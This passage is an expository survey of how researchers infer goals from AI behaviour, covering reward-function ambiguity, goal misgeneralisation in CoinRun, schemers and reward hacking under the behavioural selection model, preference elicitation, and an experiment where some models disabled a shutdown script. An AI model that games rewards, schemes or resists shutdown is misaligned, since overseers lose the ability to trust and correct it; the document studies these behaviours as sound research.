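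A reward function that is zero everywhere fits every policy, because all policies get the same total reward. We can also construct a reward function that makes a given policy better than all the others, by giving the agent 1 for each step where it does what that policy prescribes and 0 for any other step. If the policy is to spin on the spot forever, a robot that does so gets the highest possible total, and a robot that does anything else gets less.

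This matters for a well-known argument that capable AI systems will have goals. If a system prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, someone could charge it a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle until it had no money left. A capable system presumably wouldn't let this happen, and some theorems show that an agent that avoids such losses, and meets some further conditions, acts as if it maximises expected utility. But the spinning robot also maximises a utility function, and it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. So the fact that some utility function fits a system's behaviour isn't enough to show that the system has a goal.

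The conclusion changes if we restrict what the utility function may reward. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* shows that any policy is optimal if we may choose the rewards at every step, since we can make each step's reward large enough to outweigh everything later. We can't do this if only the final state has value. Suppose a robot can take parcels to either of two rooms, and it always takes those from the lobby to the first room and those from the yard to the second. If it cares only about where the parcels end up, preferring either room would make one of these choices a mistake, so its behaviour is optimal only if it values the two rooms equally.

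We need some reason to think that a system cares only about final outcomes. Its policy doesn't provide one, but its training might. If engineers scored a robot only on where its parcels were at the end of the day, it would be surprising if the robot had learned to value spinning for its own sake. That inference is reasonable, but it relies on the robot's history rather than its policy.

### Moving the reward without changing the policy

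Even if we exclude reward functions that simply endorse whatever the agent does, many different ones still fit the same policy. Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada studied one source of this ambiguity in 1999. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, which researchers call a potential. Then replace the reward *r* for a step from state *s* to state *s*′ with

*r*′ = *r* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

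This is called potential shaping. To see what it does to a whole route, suppose the agent goes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ. The first step adds γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀) to the total. The second step adds γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁), discounted by γ, which comes to γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁). The two γΦ(*s*₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later state along the way. All that remains is

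γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

If the potential is zero wherever a route can end, the total reward of every route from *s*₀ changes by the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀). The same holds for endless routes if Φ is bounded, because the first term then shrinks to zero. The best route therefore remains the best, whatever potentials we choose for the states in between.

For example, let γ be 0.9. An agent in state S can leave by an exit, for a reward of 5, or go through a hall H to a room G, for a reward of 10. The 10 comes one step later, so the route through the hall is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. This is more than 5, so the agent goes to G. Now let Φ(H) = 20 and let Φ be zero everywhere else.

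| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to exit | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| S to H | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 | 18 |
| H to G | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |

The exit is still worth 5, and the route through the hall is still worth 18 + 0.9 × (−10) = 9. But someone who inferred the agent's goal from the shaped rewards would conclude that it values the hall and tolerates the room, when under the original rewards it values the room and is indifferent to the hall.

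The two functions seem to describe the same goal if a goal is just whatever ranks the routes. A courier firm could pay its driver 10 on delivery, or pay 18 at the halfway point and take 10 back at the end, and a driver who discounts money in this way would value the job equally in both cases. But the functions differ on which moment on the route the agent values, and we can't use the policy to choose between them. Either way, a large reward for reaching a state doesn't show that the state is the agent's goal.

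### When the agent may be irrational

So far we have assumed that the agent picks the best policy for its reward function. People often fail to do what is best by their own standards, and AI systems may too. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we can infer without assuming that an agent is rational.

One way to model an agent is to divide it into a reward function and a planner. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it includes the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both parts from it. This resembles the problem of inferring probabilities and utilities from the same choices, but here the unknowns are the reward function and how the agent reasons.

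Any reward function at all fits any policy, because we can always pair it with a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward. Here are four pairs that fit the agent that goes through the hall to G:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the route worth the most | 10 at G, 5 at the exit |
| Picks the route worth the least | −10 at G, −5 at the exit |
| Goes to G whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
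| Takes the step that pays the most immediately | 1 for each step the agent in fact takes, 0 for others |

The second planner is perverse, meaning that it picks the option with the lowest reward. With the reversed rewards, the route to G is worth −9 and the exit −5, so it picks G. More generally, reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged, so we can't tell from the policy alone whether an agent is maximising a reward function or minimising its negative.

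Most people would reject the last three pairs because they seem contrived. A natural justification is Occam's razor, which recommends preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that preferring simpler pairs doesn't single out the sensible one.

If we have a program for any pair that fits, we can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes very little extra code. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. We can also add a few lines to a program for the policy to build a planner that always returns it, together with a reward of zero, so this pair is about as simple as any that fits. The greedy pair in the last row takes only slightly more code. The perverse pair differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, so those two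 are about equally simple.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible pair had a very short program and every other pair a long one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, in which operations like changing a sign take little code. This assumption is mild, and someone who rejected it would have to justify their choice of language.

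Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the contrived ones. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, although people disagree about that and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture, but even if it is wrong, we still can't use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or wants its opposite.

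The perverse planner is perhaps easier to reject on other grounds. If a desire is a state that tends to produce action towards its object, a state that leads an agent away from something at every opportunity isn't a desire for it. So the agent in the second row doesn't hate G, and its designers have just written its goals with a minus sign. This argument doesn't help with ordinary mistakes, though. Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every Friday. He may enjoy the draw and understand the odds, or he may want only money and greatly overestimate his chances. Both explanations give him a desire that usually leads to action towards its object, but they differ on how well he reasons.

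Many researchers assume that people choose well apart from random errors, and that more serious errors are rarer. This assumption poorly describes the man who overestimates his chances of winning the lottery, because he makes the same mistake every week. Each time he repeats it, a researcher who assumes random errors will become more confident that he loves the lottery. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work by Evans and colleagues that infers people's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. This method still requires a list of the biases that an agent might have.

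Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that recovering a reward function from a policy requires what they call normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these. People often agree about who is being irrational, so we must already share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann think a few minimal ones might be enough to infer the rest from data. That may be true for people, but such assumptions, like Lewis's principle of charity, are harder to justify for a trained system.

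### Changing the environment

If we assume that an agent is rational, we can narrow down its reward function by seeing what it does in other environments. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguished two kinds of ambiguity in 2016. The first, representational ambiguity, arises because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes which behaviour is best. It is harmless because these changes leave the agent's preferences in the same order. The second kind is experimental, and an observer can remove it by watching the agent behave optimally in a set of environments that covers every way actions could lead from one state to another.

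Suppose a tester locks the door between the hall and the room, so an agent that enters the hall must stay there. Under the original rewards, the hall is worth nothing, so the agent should take the exit for 5. Under the shaped rewards, it seems the agent should enter the hall. If each state has a fixed reward and the hall gives 18 for every step there, the discounted total is 18/(1 − 0.9) = 180. The tester can then tell the two reward functions apart by watching where the agent goes.

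But the test works only if rewards belong to states. If they can belong to steps, the shaping formula also applies to staying in the hall, and each step spent there gives a reward of 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2. The agent gets 18 for entering and then loses 2 at every later step, and the discounted losses add up to 18. The hall is then worth nothing overall, so the agent should take the exit under either reward function. The tester has to assume that the reward doesn't include a penalty of this kind.

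Amin and Singh's approach also assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment and keeps the same reward function throughout. Nobody could build every possible environment for a realistic system. Armstrong and Mindermann add that even this much testing may not remove the ambiguity they describe. A perverse planner paired with a reversed reward function behaves the same way as the sensible pair in each new environment, so testing in more environments doesn't distinguish the two pairs.

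### Known noise and different discount rates

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about its rewards than one that never does, provided we know how the chance of a mistake depends on those rewards. Suppose the odds that our agent picks the hall over the exit are *e*^(*difference*/4) to 1, where the difference is the value of the hall route minus the value of the exit route. The routes are worth 9 and 5, so the odds are *e* to 1 and the agent picks the hall about 73% of the time. If all the rewards were twice as large, the difference would be 8 and the agent would pick the hall about 88% of the time. An observer can therefore work out the size of the agent's preference, as well as its direction, from how often it picks each route.

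This depends on knowing the noise level, 4. Otherwise, the observer couldn't tell the agent from one with twice the rewards and twice the noise. Even with the noise level known, the ambiguity from shaping remains, because the routes are worth 9 and 5 under both sets of rewards.

A different discount factor can separate the two reward functions. Suppose γ falls to 0.5 and the rewards for each step stay the same. On the original rewards, the hall route is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as the exit, so the agent should pick each half the time. On the shaped rewards, the hall route is worth 18 + 0.5 × (−10) = 13, so the agent should pick it about 88% of the time. The predictions differ because the shaping terms cancel only when the discount factor is 0.9, the value we used in the shaping formula.

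Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved a general result of this kind in 2021. If an agent chooses with a known form of noise, and we observe its policy under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments, then under suitable conditions we can recover its reward function up to a constant. A tester might imitate a lower discount factor by ending runs at random. If the agent's discount factor γ is 0.9 and each run has a 4/9 chance of ending after any step, later rewards count as though γ were 0.5. This works only if the agent knows about the interruptions, takes them into account, and still wants the same things as before.

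These results show that a full policy can determine a reward function if we already know how the agent turns rewards into choices. That may be a fair assumption for a system that engineers designed to choose in a certain way, but how a trained language model makes choices is part of what researchers are trying to find out.

### Predicting an agent without knowing everything about it

We often want to know an AI's goal so that we can predict what it will do. Bellot and colleagues calculate how much an observer can predict about an AI's behaviour in a new environment, assuming that the AI correctly predicted the effects of its decisions in the old environment, that it always chooses what it expects to score best, and that the observer can see the score.

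In the example of the medical AI and its two treatments, we can work out the limits by counting patients. Blood pressure is at the relevant level in 40% of the original patients. The second treatment succeeds in all of these, or 40% of all patients, and the first in half of them, or 20%. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond if a drug held their blood pressure at that level. So the AI might expect the second treatment to succeed in anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and the first in anywhere from 20% to 80%. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

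The observer could conclude more if the observed cases were more like the new ones. Suppose 90% of the original patients had the relevant blood pressure. Suppose also that, counting only successes in patients with that blood pressure, the second treatment succeeded in 80% of all patients and the first in 10%. The AI would expect the second treatment to succeed in 80% to 90% of new patients and the first in 10% to 20%. An AI that met the three assumptions would therefore never choose the first treatment, whatever else it believed about the world.

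Bellot and colleagues prove that their condition for this sort of case is exact, meaning that if it doesn't rule out a decision, the AI would make that decision under some model of the world that fits the observations. Observing the AI in several environments lets the observer rule out more decisions. If the AI knows that something about the environment has changed but the observer doesn't know how, the observer can't rule out any decisions.

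They also relax each of the three assumptions. In the original example, the second treatment's expected success rate could be as much as 0.4 below the first's. If the AI's probabilities may differ slightly from the true ones, the possible gap rises to 0.55. If the AI ignores small differences between options, an observer can rule out a decision only when another is better by a wide enough margin.

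The assumption about how the score relates to a system's goal is the most important one for inferring that goal. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has come to pursue its own notion of health rather than the medical test result that observers record. If a good test result means that the patient is healthy by the AI's standard at least 90% of the time, the possible shortfall is at most 0.64. If we know nothing about how the two are related, the shortfall could be as much as 1, so the observations don't help at all. An observer who wants to predict what the AI will do must therefore already know something about its goal.

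Even if we know an AI's goal, we can't determine all of its beliefs from its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues ask whether an AI thinks its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have fared just as well if they had belonged to a different group. They show that any observed behaviour is compatible with the AI believing its decisions are fair. So we could never conclude from behaviour alone that the AI meant to be unfair by this standard, nor could we conclude that it meant to be even roughly fair.

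### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal for a system whether or not the system has one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how far a system can be seen as pursuing a goal at all, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It is based on Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system if doing so helps us predict it.

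To use it, we pick a utility function and work out how an agent would behave at each level of success in pursuing that utility, assuming that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible (that is, has maximum entropy). In simple cases, the agent picks each option with a probability proportional to *e*^(β × *utility*), where β measures how reliably it picks better options. We then choose the β that best predicts the real system's behaviour, and measure how much better this prediction is than assuming that the system acts at random.

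In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction gives an 80% chance to each move towards the cheese. We score a prediction by the average logarithm of the probability that it gave to what happened, which here is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

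A random guess scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random has 0.

The measure has some attractive properties. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. A system also scores zero for anything it can't affect. If we don't know which utility function to test, we can try a class of them and take the highest score.

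The measure inherits some of the ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for wanting it, because reversing every utility doesn't change the score. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign when a system does worse than chance, though they leave it out for simplicity. That would give the runaway mouse a negative score, but only by assuming that the mouse isn't perversely acting against its own goal. The measure also can't distinguish the original rewards in the hall example from the shaped ones, because it uses only the total value of each route.

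This measure also has trouble separating means from ends. Suppose a robot's actions affect next week's deliveries only through where the parcels are tomorrow. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the robot must then score at least as high for tomorrow's positions as for next week's deliveries, as long as we allow every utility function over each. They see this as an advantage because we don't have to look far into the future to find signs of a goal. But the scores give us no reason to say that the robot cares about the deliveries themselves.

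The experimenters tested the measure on a small simulated grid, where an agent has to reach a goal without the wind blowing it over a cliff. As expected, the score fell as they made the agent behave more randomly. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, and tested policies that were optimal for each version. The score fell for the reward function the agent was maximising, because more policies now did well by accident. But when they searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The agent headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted the narrower goal of reaching just those squares. In this case, the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour differed from the one used to produce its policy.

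### What a score depends on

The score can depend heavily on which variables we measure. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score if the utility function can reward the system's own actions, as with the spinning robot. For the same reason, measuring how far a language model aims at the text it produces would tell us little. If we instead leave out what a system is pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that a score shows how much evidence of goal-directedness a set of variables provides, and that a low score needn't mean that a system has no goal.

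The score also depends on where the system spends its time. Two almost identical policies could take different first steps, end up in different places and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal might be one that still predicts the system's behaviour when circumstances change. They leave this to future work, and think that examining a system's internals could also help if the methods for doing so improve.

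*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues, more radically, that such scores can't objectively measure goal-directedness and show only how well a formal model fits a system. Several of its examples are variations on the mouse. If there is no cheese, looking for cheese is no different from wandering about. A stone in the mouse's place can't move, so its best and worst behaviour are the same. And if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse trying to reach it would look no different from one that wasn't.

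These examples show that a score of zero can mean very different things. The mouse with no cheese may badly want some, while the stone presumably wants nothing. But this is a familiar limitation of tests, and we can address it in the mouse's case by providing cheese. The examples don't show that there is no fact about what the mouse wants.

A more serious difficulty is deciding how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or anything that stops it being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* also considers a case with two mice. Each may choose its moves partly by guessing what the other will do, but the simple diagrams behind the measure rule out such circular influence. Models from game theory can handle these cases, but they need further assumptions about what the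 mice know and whether they are competing, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

A score that depends on a model can still be objective in one sense. Anyone who uses the same variables and the same class of utility functions will get 0.19 for the first mouse, just as anyone can check that one sentence about the charger covers 2,500 of the corridor robot's routes. But we can't treat 0.19 as the amount of goal in the mouse, because a different choice of variables would have given a different number. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* accepts that such measures may be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions.

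More testing can settle some questions about how finely to describe the goal. If we swap the cheese for another piece and the mouse loses interest, it wanted that particular piece. If it eats bread just as eagerly, it probably wanted food. But suppose one mouse wants food and another wants only to stop feeling hungry, and in every situation we could put them in, only eating stops the hunger. The two mice would then get the same score for each goal, and no further test of their behaviour could tell them apart.

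## Goals inferred from what trained models do

Researchers can observe a trained model in only some of the situations it might meet, mostly ones like those in its training. They have to guess how it would behave in the others before they can ask which goal fits its behaviour as a whole. The best-known experiment on such guesses used a video game, and its agent resembled the corridor robot whose charger and post room were both on the left.

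### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a player starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points. Nothing else earns points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so a network couldn't do well by memorising one sequence of moves.

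The experimenters then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. In a clear case of goal misgeneralisation, the agent generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, competently dodging obstacles on the way.

Moving the coin ruled out one goal but left several others possible. The agent might have been trying to go right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these two goals by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

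The training method also gave the agent a second part, called the critic, which estimates how many points are still to come. Its estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The part that chose the moves, however, favoured going right. Anyone who asks what the agent as a whole valued has to decide which part to go by, or whether the question has a single answer.

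In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When testers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it usually went to the gem (89% of the time in 102 runs, leaving out those where the red line was in its way). Nothing in training had favoured colour over shape, so the training record could not have revealed this tendency. The tendency is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to find lines.

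A third game separated a means from an end. The agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were now useless.

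Langosco and colleagues tested whether these agents had goals at all by comparing two kinds of explanation for an agent's route through a small grid: either it was heading for some square, or it was following a fixed rule for moving, with no goal. The comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was pursuing a goal when it reliably went to where its target used to be, but only 0.07 when it had memorised one route and got stuck after the testers moved its starting point. This method helps distinguish pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence, but it requires a list of possible goals and a starting probability for each, and the calculation becomes unmanageable in large environments.

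### What later work on CoinRun found

A little variety in training is enough to prevent the mistake. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and then spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level. Agents trained this way also found coins outside that area.

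More recent work looks for such levels automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that it helps to train on levels where the agent has high regret, meaning it scores far below the best possible score. An agent that only goes right has high regret on a level with the coin on the left, so this method tends to select levels that distinguish the two goals.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) shows how misleading a success rate can be as evidence of an agent's goal. Its ordinary agent, trained with the coin always on the right, got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels where the coin's position was random. A player that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent could have gained the other 3.63 percentage points by avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. Individual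 runs supported this explanation. In one, the coin lay behind the agent while it kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested their company's proprietary method. It compared pictures from the new levels with earlier ones and constructed two possible rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side. A person then picked the correct one. After further training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that aimed at the average of the two rewards, without this choice, got it in 65.42%. The method therefore requires only a single choice from a person, but that person still has to know that the coin is what matters.

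### Motivations that survive training

"Go right" and "get the coin" are both goals about things in the game. A system that understood how its training worked could also have goals about the training itself, and some of these would produce exactly the behaviour its trainers rewarded. The behavioural selection model is an attempt to work out which motivations could survive training. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post by the model's author, starts with "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever in a system chooses its actions. A pattern is more likely to survive if the actions it chooses cause training to keep it.

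Suppose engineers train a model to write code, and an automatic test scores each program. Code that passes the test earns a reward, the reward strengthens the pattern that produced the code, and the pattern then influences what the model does in deployment, when people use it. That influence might in turn bring power over what happens later. The main candidates aim at different points along this chain:

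- A kludge is a collection of motives aimed at things that come before the reward. One motive might be to write the expected answers directly into the code, and another to tell users what they want to hear.
- A fitness-seeker wants the reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake.
- A schemer has some long-term aim, which could be almost anything, and wants influence in deployment because it would help with that aim.

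All three would pass the test, and all would write in the expected answers if that earned more reward than honest work. Researchers call this reward hacking. We can't conclude from reward hacking that a model wants reward, because the same behaviour could come from a few habits that happened to be rewarded in training.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides the second group further. One system might want a high total reward for the current episode (a set of actions that share a reward). Another might care only about having its present action reinforced. These two behave the same way if the whole reward comes at the end of the episode, as is common when training language models. A third might want to influence deployment and be willing to give up reward now to do so.

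Since these systems all behave about equally well by the trainers' standard, something else must determine which one emerges. Redwood Research suggests that training may favour a single simple goal because it applies everywhere and so gets reinforced more often. This would favour fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. But a schemer must also work out that seeking reward serves its long-term aim. If training never requires that reasoning to reach a different conclusion, the reasoning may disappear, leaving a system that pursues reward for its own sake. This argument about how training probably works is plausible, but it gives little help with identifying a particular model's motivation.

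A model that wants what its makers want can also keep that motivation through training. Redwood Research mentions inoculation prompting, in which trainers tell the model that a shortcut is acceptable in training, so that it can take the shortcut without learning to be dishonest. Such a model may then earn nearly as much reward as models with other motivations.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that the model leaves out how AI systems might change their own motivations by reflecting on them, which might turn out to be the most important influence. It also predicts that something like cultural evolution will matter once AI systems have better memory and communicate more. So even if we knew what training had selected, we might not know what a system wants after a year of use.

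The candidates cannot pretend perfectly, so some possible input would tell them apart, but developers have to find it. One proposal, which Redwood Research calls an honest test, is for the developers to truthfully offer the system control over its own training inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that cares only about reward on the current episode should accept, even if the developers will then refuse to deploy it. A schemer should decline, because accepting would make it lose its chance of influence. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would also decline, and so, presumably, would a well-behaved system. The test can therefore expose a system that cares only about reward on the current episode, but it doesn't distinguish between the others.

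The test also depends on the system believing the offer. It may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train it not to do the same again. If they do train it on its answers, it may learn only to distrust such offers.

### Recovering goals that researchers assigned

Experiments on real motivations have no known correct answers against which to check their inferences. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) created known answers by telling a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, what to want. The model played a text adventure on a ten-by-ten grid under 36 profiles, each combining one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration and speed) with one of nine moral outlooks from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, such as Lawful Good or Chaotic Evil. These outlooks, which Starace and Soule call belief systems, are closer to basic values than to beliefs about how things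 are.

The model played 17,400 episodes, of which 10,338 remained after filtering. Other neural networks then learned to identify the profile from the record of an episode. They identified the motivation with 98% to 100% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. The best network identified the moral outlook only 34.0% of the time, where guessing would give about 11%.

The predictions supplied 1.95 of the 2 bits of information (log₂ 4) needed to pick out one of four equally likely motivations, but only 0.52 of the roughly 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) needed to pick out one of nine outlooks.

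Starace and Soule explain the gap by the fact that different values can lead to the same action. A player might help a stranger out of compassion, because a rule requires it, or to keep a balance. Exploiting the stranger fits fewer outlooks. In line with this, the network identified the three evil outlooks 43.0% of the time on average and the three good ones 30.5%.

The near-perfect result for motivations is less impressive than it looks, because the experiment made motivations easier to infer. The game presented choices designed to separate them, such as a heavy golden idol that a player who wants wealth should take and a player who wants speed should leave. The experimenters also included an episode only if the model had acted in line with its profile on at least 70% of the available score, which removed many of the cases where the motivation would have been hard to see. Finally, the networks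 read the player's questions as well as its actions, and a player who asks what a sceptre is worth largely reveals that it wants wealth.

The scoring was sometimes odd. In one example, a Chaotic Evil player motivated by speed refused a cruel warden's offer of power and reported him to the authorities. This action scored 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the player's profile.

The networks' accuracy fell sharply on play by three other language models, to between 59% and 64% for motivations and between 11% and 22% for moral outlooks. Some of the drop may be due to a change in writing style, since the networks had learned from one model's text. Whatever the cause, a method that works on one model can fail on another without warning.

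The networks also only had to choose from a known list of four goals, whereas someone watching a new AI system has no such list. The language model was playing a character, so the experiment measured how well the networks could recognise a goal assigned by a prompt. The model might have had some goal of its own, such as following its instructions, in all 17,400 episodes.

### Asking a model which outcome it prefers

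One can also ask a model to choose between outcomes instead of watching it act. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and it had to answer "A" or "B".

Models don't always give the same answer, so the experimenters repeated the questions and fitted a statistical model to the results. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

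Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)),

where Φ is the function that gives the share of a standard bell curve below a number. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, this is Φ(1), or about 84%.

Mazeika and colleagues found that these utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also less likely to prefer one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. In the largest models, such cycles occurred in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

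Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of *N* lives in each country, then calculated which numbers of lives had equal utility. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the same model may deny preferring one country's population if asked directly. They conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

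### Wording, order and several rankings at once

Many models tend to choose whichever option comes first, or the one labelled with a certain letter. To allow for this, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always answers "A" then chooses each outcome half the time and counts as indifferent between them.

Averaging over the two orders is a sensible correction if order merely adds a bias on top of a preference, but it can also hide how much the order matters. Suppose one model chooses the parrot every time when it comes first and 20% of the time when it comes second, while another chooses it 60% of the time in either position. Both averages are 60%, so the fitted utilities could be the same, even though order ought to be irrelevant and only the second model's preference is unaffected by it.

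In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether inconsistencies in models' answers come only from wording and order. They asked seven models to compare jokes, cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people whom a runaway car might kill. They varied the wording, order and labels, then looked for inconsistencies within a fixed wording and order.

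Their test is stricter than a search for cycles. If a model has one ranking and its mistakes are random in the usual way, it should choose between items far apart in the ranking at least as consistently as between closer ones. For example, if it picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If it picks A over C only 60% of the time, there is no cycle, but a single ranking with that kind of noise can't explain the result.

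Chawla and colleagues found significant violations of transitivity in every combination of model and task, even with wording and order held fixed, so bias from wording and order can't fully explain them. One model, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

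A language model may contain several consistent rankings of the same options and draw on a different one each time. If it uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each, it will pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Every ranking is consistent, but the overall choices form a cycle, as can happen in an election when every voter has consistent preferences. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted the language models' choices better than one with a single ranking.

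If this is right, a fitted utility function might describe no preference that the language model ever acts on, just as the average of several people's opinions may be nobody's opinion. But a ranking isn't necessarily a set of values. It took the equivalent of 4.86 rankings to account for one model's answers about which city has more people, and that model presumably doesn't have five competing views about what populations ought to be. The method also recovers rankings less reliably when there are as many as five. Chawla and colleagues say only that the models behave *as if* they had such rankings, and they make no claim about the mechanism.

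These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because the seven models were fairly small, the items were different, and a set of choices can fail the stricter test while containing very few cycles.

### Preferences that don't motivate

Even if a model's choices fit a single ranking, it might not act on that ranking. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven newer models give coherent answers, with fitted utilities predicting 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations. The prompt described the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

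Other language models judged pairs of these texts without being told which outcome each was written for. They picked the text written for the favoured outcome as better 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement.

When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea for effort to the prompt, the work improved in 25 of the 28 combinations. This rules out explaining the null result by saying that the models were already doing their best or that the judges couldn't tell good work from bad. The promised outcomes could also affect quality. When a win would have funded something generally harmful, the judges preferred the resulting text to a version with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

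This is strong evidence against reading the rankings as desires in the ordinary sense. If someone says she would much rather save a thousand lives than ten, we expect her to try harder when a thousand are at stake. Alternatively, a model may not believe that an essay competition will save anyone, or it may think it owes the user good work regardless of the prize. Models' reaction to harmful outcomes suggests that they don't simply ignore such promises, though this reaction may come from specific training to avoid harm.

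Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models picked their highest-utility outcome more than 60% of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. These questions are still about preferences, only without the two lettered options. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether such preferences have any influence on a task about something else.

### Shutdown and the search for a motive

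In 2025 Palisade Research gave language models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would make their computer shut down. The prompt told the models to allow the shutdown, but some disabled the shutdown script and carried on. Among OpenAI's models, o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs and codex-mini in 12.

A desire to keep running would explain this resistance to shutdown, but so would unclear instructions. The prompt asked the model to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, without specifying which mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) rewrote the prompt to give priority to allowing the shutdown. The resistance disappeared in the models they tested, including o3. They also asked models to shut themselves down in the middle of a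 task, and the models complied.

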